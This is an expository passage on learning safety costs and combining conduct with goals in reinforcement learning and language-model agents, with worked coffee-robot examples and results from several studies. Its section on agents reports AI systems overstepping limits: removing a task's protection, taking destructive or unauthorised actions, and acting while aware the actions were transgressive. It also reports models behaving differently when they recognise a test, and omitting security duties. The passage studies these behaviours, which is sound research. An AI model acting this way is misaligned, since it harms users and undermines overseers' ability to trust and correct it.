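The method still worked fairly well when the researchers built the world model from 25 recordings instead of 600, but not when they used only 10. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the driving much worse. The reward model had apparently learned to favour grey and avoid green, which is a reasonable description of safety in this game but not in general. The main results are also based on one person's judgements.

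### Several hazards at once

In a harder version of the game, the track also has potholes and other cars. The rater names the most serious problem in a pair of clips, and each type of problem has its own label. Small changes to these labels can have large effects on the reward gap. A label of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.9 and a label of 0.98 to a gap of 3.9, while a label of 1 sets no limit on the gap.

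When the road had potholes but no other cars, labelling preferences about both hazards (potholes and grass) 1 and ordinary preferences 0.75 made the car safer than labelling everything 1. It also raised the driving score, because the car got stuck in potholes less often. When the researchers lowered the pothole label to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. When they lowered the grass label instead, the car hit fewer potholes but left the road more often.

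This changed when Kazantzidis and colleagues added other cars. Giving ordinary preferences a weight of 0.75 reduced collisions with cars but increased driving on grass and through potholes. They explain that some ordinary preferences also contained information about safety, because the rater had marked down clips that ended with the car heading for an obstacle it hadn't yet reached. Giving these preferences less weight made the car less cautious. A yes-or-no question about safety can miss such cases.

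One hazard can also lead to another. When the researchers lowered the label for collisions to 0.98, the car hit more cars, and these collisions pushed it into more potholes.

### Learning a limit instead of a reward

A penalty in the reward works like a price, and the agent will pay it if the rest of the task is worth enough. A *constraint* instead limits how much unsafe behaviour the agent may produce, whatever reward it would gain. In the standard form, each action *a* in situation *s* has a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and a separate cost *c*(*s*, *a*), and the agent should

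maximise the expected value of Σ *r* while keeping the expected value of Σ *c* at or below *d*

The designer chooses the limit *d*. Enforcing it is a separate problem from learning the costs.

One way to learn costs is to ask people whether a whole attempt was safe. The model gives each step a cost *c* of zero or more and predicts that a rater will call the attempt safe with probability exp(−Σ *c*). Suppose a rater calls it safe when a coffee robot crosses the hall and hands over the cup, but unsafe when the robot also brushes against someone's chair. The first rating suggests that crossing the hall and handing over the cup have low costs, so the model attributes most of the second attempt's cost to brushing against the chair. Comparisons between clips don't support this inference, because the preferred clip can still contain something dangerous.

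Outcome bias can make these costs misleading. If raters object to a shortcut only in the one attempt in 20 that ends in a collision, its learned cost is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, no matter how serious the injuries are.

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers costs from demonstrations. It first trains an agent to maximise the task's reward. If the agent cuts across a rug that the demonstrators always walked around, the method raises the cost of stepping on the rug, retrains the agent and compares its behaviour with the demonstrations again. It repeats this until the agent behaves much like the demonstrators.

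*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) points out that this method assumes the designer knows which reward the demonstrators were pursuing. If the designer doesn't, the method can mistake a personal preference for a prohibition. For example, if someone takes a detour to enjoy the view from a window, the direct route will look forbidden. A related method infers constraints from people's preferences between demonstrations. Another, Safe RLHF, learns a reward and a cost from separate types of preference labels, so raters have to judge task performance and safety separately.

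### Finding the safety standard that a crowd shares

Lin and Brown try to learn which actions are unsafe from ordinary preferences, without separate safety labels. They assume that people want different things from an agent but agree on what it must never do. They therefore model each person's reward as the sum of a personal part and a shared part. The shared part is −*K* for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise.

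If *K* is large enough, everyone prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. Suppose clips last 10 steps and the personal reward for each step lies between −1 and 1. The personal totals of two clips can then differ by at most 20, so one unsafe action outweighs any difference in personal reward if *K* is above 20. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited preferences from such a crowd will also rank all safe clips above all unsafe ones.

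This learned reward could be added to the reward for a new task, but it also contains the crowd's personal tastes. In one test, all the simulated users wanted a robot to avoid certain areas, but most of the preferences came from users who wanted it to stay still, and the rest from users who wanted it to run. The reward model learned to penalise entering those areas, but also to favour staying still. Lin and Brown prove that a large enough majority determines the model's whole ranking. With ten possible trajectories, a group that supplies more than 90% of the preferences is always large enough.

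The paper's own method combines behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network takes a set of comparisons from one user and summarises that user's tastes as a short code. The method then trains a policy to behave as a user with a given code would like, so each code produces a different *skill*, such as running at a particular speed while staying out of forbidden areas. For a new task, a second policy learns which skill to use at each moment, using only the task's reward. Since every skill avoids what the whole crowd dislikes, a combination of them should avoid it too.

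Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated robot tasks. In the table, a reward of 1 is the reward earned by a method that knows the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 is the cost incurred by an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Average reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and crowd reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward and a reward learned from safety-only preferences | 1.04 | 0.01 |
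| Combined skills, learned through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Combined skills, learned directly from preferences | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Combining skills worked better on average than adding the crowd reward, but not on every measure in every task. On a reaching task, for example, the skills learned through a reward model had a safety cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for adding the rewards. Preferences about safety alone gave the best results, so asking raters about safety separately still has an advantage where practical.

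Combining skills helped most when one group supplied ten times as many preferences as the others. The method's average results changed by less than 0.02, while the average results from adding the rewards together worsened by at least 0.1. With a high weight on the crowd reward, the robot stayed safe but did well only on tasks that suited the majority.

In these tests, a formula rather than people generated the preferences, and the shared safety rule was built into it. Flipping some of the answers at random made the agents less safe. Real crowds may not share a rule, as with the people who disagree about how fast a robot should move in a corridor. If everyone does share a harmless habit, the method will preserve that too.

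The method's safety guarantee also requires every skill to be optimal in any situation. An agent might switch halfway from a skill that passes a person on the left to one that passes on the right. The second skill then has to work from a position it might never have reached by itself. Lin and Brown prove a limit on the number of violations when skills are imperfect, but the limit rises as the skills get worse.

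In a small additional test, an agent chose between safe and harmful text responses. Combining skills reduced the safety cost from 0.24 to 0, but it also reduced the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

### Agents that do more than their users asked

Language-model agents can send messages, change files and use people's accounts, so they can do damage in more ways than a car on a track. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to delete tasks from a list, one of which is protected. The agent tries to remove the protection so it can delete that task too. This brings it closer to the stated goal, but most users would object.

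Developers report some tests for such behaviour in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews of its actions, and how it behaves in realistic work environments. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data or obtaining excessive access.

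OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test designed in response to a real incident. The test gives the model a difficult or impossible task that may lead it to go beyond its authorised target. Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in the released product, and Astra did so in none.

OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on its own coding work. Astra received about half as many of the most serious flags as Sol, which were for behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It received almost the same number of less serious flags. This is a much smaller improvement than the fall from 48% to zero. Training may have changed the model's general conduct less than it changed the specific behaviour OpenAI was looking for, although the tests also differ in other ways.

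The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested seemed to break norms mainly because they didn't recognise that a norm applied. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, but measurements of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If Anthropic's interpretation is right, Mythos 5 already recognises unsafe actions, so teaching it to recognise them wouldn't be enough.

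Destructive actions are rare in ordinary use, so developers need ways to produce more of them. Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in an artificial computer system and on resampled transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Resampling lets a developer return to a risky moment in a recorded session and see what the model does over many tries.

Such tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says they should act consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them, and that even in an apparent test it is prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". This matters for side effects because a model that thinks files are fake has less reason to avoid deleting them.

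The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how far the latest Claude models meet this standard. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Claude Opus 5.5, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the audits make the models look safer than they are.

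Wan and colleagues propose that agents write their own constraints. Before acting, the agent lists three to five safety rules for the task, such as not deleting protected files. It then generates several possible actions, combines and revises them, and has a separate model, GPT-4o, choose the one that best balances safety and usefulness. If every option breaks the rules, the agent stops.

In simulated tasks with software tools, this reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4 and from 33.1% to 6.3% for Llama 3.1. Helpfulness ratings changed little. But GPT-4 also judged what counted as unsafe, and it may overlook the same risks as the closely related model that chose the actions. All the agents tested were much older than today's leading models.

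### Duties that an agent leaves out

Rules such as "do not delete protected files" forbid actions, but an agent can also cause harm by leaving something undone. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The feature passed its tests, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could still give someone access.

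Feng and colleagues looked at how often this happens in SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's code works and is secure. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify each result that worked but was insecure by whether the agent had done something forbidden, failed to do something required, or both.

| Agent's model | Insecure | Forbidden action | Omitted duty |
|---|---|---|---|
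| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

Of the GLM-5.3 agent's attempts, 50.8% were insecure only because of an omission, which is nearly two thirds of all its insecure attempts. A monitor that caught every forbidden action would still miss these.

The exact split depends partly on how the judge model describes a fault. Someone could say that the agent failed to add an expiry check, or that it wrote an insecure login page, which sounds more like a forbidden action. But the description affects what a monitor looks for. Each line of the login code may look harmless, and only someone who asks what else the feature needs will notice the fault.

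Omissions are hard to learn from clips. A rater can see the moment a collision happens and a reward model can penalise it, but a missing check can't be tied to one moment because the agent could still do the check at any time before finishing. Raters therefore need to see the complete attempt and know what a careful worker would have done.

Current models are poor at spotting omissions. Feng and colleagues built a test from 240 real agent trajectories, half of which omitted at least one duty. Two experienced software engineers corrected the labels, and before discussing their differences they agreed on the full set of omissions in 82% of cases. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of the omitted duties. No model identified exactly the right set of omissions in more than 10% of cases. The models did worse when a duty arose early in the attempt or when several were outstanding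 at once.

The researchers then trained their own monitor on 40,000 artificial examples. They decided in advance which duties the agent in each example would neglect, so they knew the correct answers without labelling real attempts. The monitor found 58% of the omissions in the test and gave exactly the right set in 22% of cases. When an agent worked with a version of this monitor, the share of tasks it completed securely rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

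## Combining the conduct score with the goal

Even when a designer can score an agent's conduct or detect its violations, the agent needs a rule for weighing conduct against the goal. The rule matters most when the two conflict.

Suppose the coffee robot can take two routes. On the quick route it always delivers the cup but brushes against two people. On the clean route it waits for the corridor to empty and touches nobody, but by then the person who wanted the coffee has often left, so the robot delivers the cup only 30% of the time. The designer values a delivery at 10 points and counts each brush as one violation.

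### Adding the two signals

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

total = outcome reward − *w* × number of violations

If *w* is 3, the quick route scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the clean route scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the robot takes the quick route. It switches to the clean route if *w* is above 3.5. A designer who has a learned conduct score can add it to the outcome reward instead of subtracting a penalty for violations.

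A weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a third route succeeds 60% of the time with one violation, and so scores 6 − *w*. It beats the quick route only if *w* is above 4 and the clean route only if *w* is below 3, so no weight selects it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs when the agent must follow one fixed behaviour, but not when it can choose at random. A robot that chose between the quick and clean routes by coin toss would also average one violation, but would succeed 65% of the time. People in the corridor might still prefer a robot that always behaves tolerably to one that is rude on half its trips.

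### Penalising flagged actions

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, use a classifier to flag bad actions, and lower the value of those actions when the agent chooses what to do. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let *f*(*a*) be the classifier's score for how bad the action is. The agent then chooses by

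*Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *p* if *f*(*a*) is above a threshold *τ*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) otherwise

With a penalty *p* of 10, flagging the first step of the quick route reduces the route's value from 10 to 0, so the robot takes the clean route, which has a value of 3. If the step's score falls just below the threshold, no penalty applies and the robot takes the quick route.

This rule can also act too late. If the robot learns *Q* from the outcome reward alone, *Q* doesn't include penalties for later actions. When both routes begin with a harmless turn, the quick one still looks better, and the robot may meet the first person when it can no longer avoid them.

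### Enforcing a limit

Under a constraint, the robot must take the clean route if the limit *d* on expected violations is 0, and can take the quick one if *d* is 2. With a limit of 1, its best policy is to take each route half the time.

The usual way to enforce the limit is to train the agent on a weighted sum whose weight *λ*, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. Let *J*ᵣ be the policy's expected outcome reward and *J*꜀ its expected violations. The agent maximises

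*J*ᵣ − *λ*(*J*꜀ − *d*)

while the training program repeatedly updates the multiplier:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*J*꜀ − *d*))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *λ* as "a learned price of constraint violation". *λ* rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. The constant *η* sets how fast *λ* changes.

Suppose the limit is 1, *λ* starts at 3 and *η* is 0.3. The robot takes the quick route, so *λ* rises to 3.3 and then to 3.6. The quick route is now worth 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, leaving out the constant *λd*, which is the same for both routes. The clean route is worth 3, so the robot switches. The clean route has no violations, so *λ* falls back to 3.3 and the robot returns to the quick route. This cycle repeats until training ends. The robot meets the limit on average over training, but a copy saved at any one moment takes the same route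 every time, either the quick one or the clean one.

Setting the penalty at exactly 3.5 doesn't solve this. Both routes and any mixture of them are then worth 3, so the robot has no reason to choose the mixture that meets the limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this point in general, and adds that random choices are hard to justify to users. Someone the robot brushes against is unlikely to be satisfied with the explanation that it chose its route at random with the right probabilities.

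Engineers can reduce the swings by adjusting the penalty weight according to the size of the latest violation and how fast violations are changing, as well as their accumulated total. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that such methods still oscillate and often break the limit. Their own controller reduced violations by up to 74%. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of settings kept an existing controller fairly stable.

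In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the Lagrange multiplier also depends on a vision-language model's score for how unsafe the agent's behaviour looks. Its update uses (*J*꜀ − *d*) + *k*(*v* − *m*), where *J*꜀ is the measured violations, *d* the limit on them, *v* the average score, *m* a reference level and *k* the weight on the score term. If the multiplier settles above zero, this sum must be zero, so *J*꜀ = *d* + *k*(*m* − *v*). An agent whose behaviour looks safer than the reference level can therefore exceed the limit on measured violations.

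### Strict priority

A designer can also rank the two aims. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to do as well as possible on the first aim and to use the second only to choose among the options that remain. In each situation, the agent keeps the actions that satisfy

*Q*₁(*s*, *a*) ≥ max *Q*₁(*s*, ·) − *ε*

and picks the one with the highest *Q*₂. Here *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the expected totals for the two aims, and *ε* is a small tolerance.

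If the robot ranks routes by conduct first, it takes the clean route, and would do so even if that route succeeded only 1% of the time. If it ranks them by success first, it takes the quick route, and conduct matters only between routes that succeed equally often.

Unlike a constraint, strict priority doesn't require the designer to know how safe the agent can be. If every route involves at least one brush, no policy can meet a limit of zero, and the weight that the previous method puts on violations keeps rising. Strict priority selects the route with the fewest brushes. However, a robot that never leaves the kitchen has no violations, so putting conduct first would rule out any delivery with even a slight risk of one. A larger tolerance helps, but the losses it allows at each choice add up. Skalse and colleagues' bound on the total loss is *ε* / (1 − discount factor), so with a discount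 factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 violations per choice can lead to a total loss of up to one violation. Their guarantees also apply only to the final policy, not to the agent's behaviour while it learns.

### Mixing when the agent acts

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave the trained agent unchanged and adjust its choices as it acts. The probability of each action is

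*π*(*a*) = (1 − *α*) *P*goal(*a*) + *α* *P*conduct(*a*)

*P*goal is high for actions that the agent expects to earn a lot of reward, and *P*conduct is high for actions that a classifier considers harmless. The weight *α*, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how the two are mixed. In the coffee example, the quick route has a value of 10 and the alternative has a value of 3, which gives the quick route a *P*goal of 99.9%. If the classifier gives it a *P*conduct of 2%, the robot takes it 51% of the time when the two are weighted equally (*α* = 0.5).

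The classifier's share of the decision is the same whatever is at stake, even when its scores give no useful guidance. If every available action is harmless, *P*conduct is spread roughly evenly over them, so at equal weights about half of the agent's moves are random.

The table shows what the robot does under each rule.

| Method | Setting | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3 points per violation | Quick |
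| Weighted sum | More than 3.5 points per violation | Clean |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | Classifier flags the quick route | Clean |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | Classifier misses it | Quick |
| Limit | No violations | Clean |
| Limit | One violation on average | Each half the time |
| Limit | Two violations | Quick |
| Strict priority | Conduct first | Clean |
| Strict priority | Goal first | Quick |
| Mixing when the agent acts | Equal weights | Quick 51% of the time |

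The choice of method determines what the designer has to specify, such as a weight, a limit or an order of importance. It doesn't settle how much conduct should count, because any of the methods can produce either route.

### Counting conduct only when the task succeeds

Developers of language models sometimes multiply the conduct score by the score for reaching the goal. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 0 if its answer fails the tests. If the answer passes, the reward is a second model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. A model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite the program from scratch, despite instructions not to.

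Multiplying the two scores requires no weight, but it still trades conduct against the goal. If the quick route's conduct rates 0.4 out of 1 and the clean route's rates 1, the quick route scores higher overall, 0.4 to 0.3. Every failure also earns 0, so a careful failure gets the same reward as a reckless one. That could be a serious gap, since the Qwen team found its largest differences in conduct on unsolved tasks.

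*VeriGate* (2026), which scores a model's individual reasoning steps, found that using the outcome check as a gate worked better than adding the outcome reward to every step. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a weighted sum of a rubric score and a reward for the right answer, but a confirmed serious fault cancels the credit for both.

A veto can be useful because minor merits can make up for a major failing in a sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of medical advice that runs for 2,165 characters before the instruction to call an ambulance. When the reward was a sum of separate criteria, a model could miss the one decision that mattered and regain the points with unrequested advice. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the resulting loss in quality.

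### Jiminy Cricket

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested their penalty on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures from the 1980s in which the player types commands such as "open door". Over six months, annotators read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelled morally significant actions. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where theft is a 2 and murder is a 3. When two annotators labelled the same 42 scenarios, they agreed on the type of action every time and on its seriousness 95% of the time.

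The games often reward bad conduct. Human experts wrote walkthroughs that take a direct path to the full score, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in them were immoral. In one case the player earns points for killing a lizard gruesomely.

The researchers used the labels to guide the agent in two comparisons and otherwise kept them for testing. The classifier that acted as the agent's conscience was a language model trained on everyday moral judgements, and it read each proposed action as a sentence beginning with "I". The researchers set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of acceptable actions, and they used a penalty of 10, which in practice banned flagged actions. In the table, immorality is the total seriousness of the agent's bad actions towards others in one episode.

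| Method | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Fixed penalty above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in proportion to the classifier's score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Fixed penalty, using a model of how pleasant events are | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| 0.5 points off the reward for flagged actions | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| 0.5 points off the reward, using the true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
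| Fixed penalty, using the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The fixed penalty reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its own figures. The threshold helped because the classifier gave many harmless actions a small positive score, and penalising them all added noise. Replacing the classifier with the true labels removed nearly all the remaining immorality, so the classifier's mistakes had caused most of it.

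Lowering an action's value worked better than lowering the reward, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a value penalty of 10 rules the action out, while the agent may still choose an action that loses it 0.5 points of reward. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that changing the reward has the advantage that it can take into account what an action led to.

They conclude that a conscience can improve behaviour without sacrificing performance. This holds for agents that completed less than 4% of the games. The expert walkthroughs completed all of them, with an average immorality of 14.12. A more capable agent would reach many more of the points that the games award for bad conduct, and would have to give them up to behave well. The experiment therefore shows only that much of the harm done by weak agents was unnecessary.

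### MACHIAVELLI and steering at test time

The conflict is easier to see in MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The player picks actions from a list, and agents can earn a substantial share of the points. The labels cover violations such as deception, killing and theft, as well as power-seeking and harm to other characters' wellbeing.

Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of these games to test mixing. They trained an agent on each game to earn points, then steered it with classifiers trained on other games. They compared the steered agents with an agent that Pan and colleagues had designed, which learns with a penalty on flagged actions, much like the penalty in Jiminy Cricket. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that random play averages 100.

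| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 162 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.65 | 106 |
| Steered, *α* = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Steered, *α* = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, *α* = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 |
| Steered, *α* = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering gives better alignment than training with a conscience. The violation totals alone give this some support, though the differences are small. But training with a conscience lost 2 points and removed 56 violations, whereas going from that agent to equal mixing lost another 12 points and removed only 6 more. At *α* = 0.2, the steered agent has about as many violations as the conscience-trained agent and scores 8 fewer points.

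A designer could score more points than equal mixing does, at the same level of violations, by tossing a coin before each game to choose between the conscience-trained agent and the fully steered one. This would average about 19.8 points with 100 violations, compared with 15.6 points for equal mixing.

Much of the fall in violations also seems to have little to do with ethics. When the points-trained agent was steered towards violations instead of away from them, at *α* = 0.2, violations still fell from 162 to 108, and the agent earned 19.3 points. Steering it away from violations gave 106 violations and 19.2 points. Steering in either direction therefore removed more than 50 violations, and the choice of direction changed the total by only about 2. This is probably because steering disrupts the agent's plans. If one move in five comes from the classifier, the chance that ten moves in a row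 all follow the agent's own policy is only 11%. An agent whose plans are often interrupted earns fewer points and, in games that reward bad conduct, commits fewer violations.

The totals understate what the method can do, because each agent was steered on one kind of behaviour at a time and the table averages over all of them. Agents steered away from deception at equal weights had a deception score of 79, compared with 142 for the points-trained agent and 98 for the conscience-trained one. At *α* = 0.8, the score was 71 when the researchers steered against deception and 159 when they steered towards it. So the classifiers let the user control a chosen behaviour, and change it without retraining the agent.

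That control has side effects. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Steering can also undo earlier training. Steering the conscience-trained agent towards deception raised its score from 98 to 162, above that of the agent trained only for points.

### What the classifier's errors cost

A classifier can miss a violation, which leaves the agent free to do harm, or raise a false alarm, which steers the agent away from something useful. Mujtaba and colleagues chose to miss as few violations as possible. Their classifiers caught 90% of violations on average, but the average F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, was only 24%. The reported figures imply that about one in nine of the actions flagged as killing were flagged correctly, and about one in 75 of those flagged as unfair treatment.

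The researchers consider false alarms less risky because they make the agent more cautious. That is reasonable for violations, but false alarms also make the agent earn fewer points. For example, a coffee robot that mistakes most chairs for people won't brush against anyone, but it will deliver very little coffee.

False alarms do the most damage when flagged actions are banned. If a task needs 20 particular harmless actions, and the classifier wrongly flags each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that it allows all 20 is only 12%. The agents in Jiminy Cricket lost little progress, perhaps because they rarely got far enough to need such a sequence. With a modest penalty instead of a ban, an agent can still take a flagged action that is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. But this also lets it commit real violations, so a ban suits serious harms that the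 classifier recognises reliably.

Agents may also learn to exploit the classifier's errors if they train against it.

### Setting the weight

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) measured how hard it is to find good penalty weights by trial and error. The researchers trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping enough energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, in every combination. With two requirements, 2 of 49 training runs produced a character that met both and did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 runs did.

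They then let the designer state the required rates directly and used adjustable multipliers to find the weights. This worked for each requirement separately. With five at once, the character obeyed all of them but stopped trying to reach the goal. It learned to do both only after the researchers also required it to succeed in 99% of attempts. They also gave the character an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and that rule's multiplier grew until the character's performance collapsed. Capping the multipliers' share of the total prevented this.

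Setting weights by hand is even harder when the conduct scores are learned, because learned scores have no natural unit. The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores reflects how often raters prefer one clip to the other, not how many deliveries the difference is worth. If a later group of raters answers more consistently, the gaps grow and the old weight no longer has the same effect.

Developers usually choose the weight themselves. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that learns to predict how software environments respond to an agent, combines a judge model's rubric score with a rule-based check in a ratio of 9 to 1. Developers can test whether a ratio works for a technical question like prediction accuracy, but they can't test in the same way how many brushes in a corridor are acceptable for the sake of a cup of coffee.

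To help answer that, a designer could ask raters what chance of a clean delivery they would consider as good as a guaranteed delivery with two brushes. If the answer is *q*, then 10 − 2*w* = 10*q*, so *w* = 5(1 − *q*). Someone who answers 40% puts the penalty for each brush at 3 points, and someone who answers 10% puts it at 4.5, which is enough to change the robot's route. The person waiting for coffee will probably give a different answer from the people in the corridor, who are brushed against but don't benefit from the delivery.

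A limit is easier for those people to discuss than a weight, because anyone in the office can understand a rule like "no more than one brush in 100 trips", argue about it and check it afterwards. The rule only limits the average, though, so the robot could meet it even if every brush was against the same slow walker.

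## Rewarding steps that an overseer approves of

An overseer who judges each step separately can object every time the robot squeezes past one slow walker, whom a limit on the average number of brushes can't protect. Training then rewards the robot for steps the overseer considers good, whether or not the coffee arrives. If the overseer judges each step before anyone knows the result, outcome bias can't affect the judgement.

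### From approval to process supervision

Paul Christiano, first author of the paper in which Hopper learned to backflip, calls an agent that works this way *approval-directed*. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives his definition as an agent that picks the action its operator would rate most highly on reflection. A goal-directed coffee robot looks for whatever makes delivery most likely and may find that propping open a fire door saves time, whereas an approval-directed robot predicts what its operator would think of propping the door open.

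A formal version of this definition has to specify who the operator is and what counts as reflection. The design also restricts the robot to plans whose merits the operator can recognise, because the operator gives a low rating to a step that looks pointless, even if it would turn out well.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the research organisation Ought (2022) argued more broadly that AI systems should earn trust the way the James Webb Space Telescope did. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Under this approach, an AI business adviser would learn to make decisions that look good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand, rather than learning from the profits that followed.

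Ought gives two reasons to prefer the supervisor's judgement to measured results. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, don't produce results soon enough to learn from. And a system that learns from measured results may find ways to improve the measurement instead of the result. But Ought concedes that training on results can almost always improve any single measure, and that such training has already replaced more structured methods in computer vision and language processing.

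### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, but the experiment is still one of the clearest examples of a right outcome reached through wrong conduct. The answers are whole numbers, so a program can check the outcome exactly. To measure conduct, annotators looked for reasoning mistakes in solutions that had reached the correct answer.

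One model learned by trial and error, keeping any solution with the correct final answer. Another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. The researchers also trained reward models to pick the best of 96 attempts at each problem. Some of these learned from final answers, and one learned from annotators' marks showing the first serious mistake in each solution.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
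|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, plus a reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, plus a reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Out of 100 problems, the model trained on final answers would solve about 77, 15 of them with faulty reasoning, while the imitating model would solve about 78, 9 of them with faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on final answers correctly gave 12, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". Checking only the final answer can't detect this error, which a pupil trying to learn from the solution would notice.

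The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The first two error rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both annotators marked it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one annotator is enough. Training on final answers may also harm reasoning less than the table suggests. When the researchers added it to the imitating model, faulty reasoning rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not significant. The larger gap may therefore come from what the other model never learned from people.

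Reward models trained only on final answers also judged reasoning quite well. Uesato and colleagues examined one that agreed with human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad conduct can help an agent succeed in other tasks. A wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the answer, but an agent fetching coffee can deliver it sooner by brushing past someone.

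### Step-level reward models since 2023

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. Their reward model scored a solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 95% each gave a score of 0.60. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions gave a correct answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues measured only final answers and didn't train the problem-solving model on the scores, so their results show that judging steps helps to find correct answers, but not that it improves how a model reasons.

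Hand-labelling steps is expensive, so researchers have automated it. One approach, which *PRO-Step* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work, is to have a model continue from a step many times and measure how often it reaches the right answer. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), step-level models for agents also rely on eventual outcomes, because it is often unclear whether a single action is correct.

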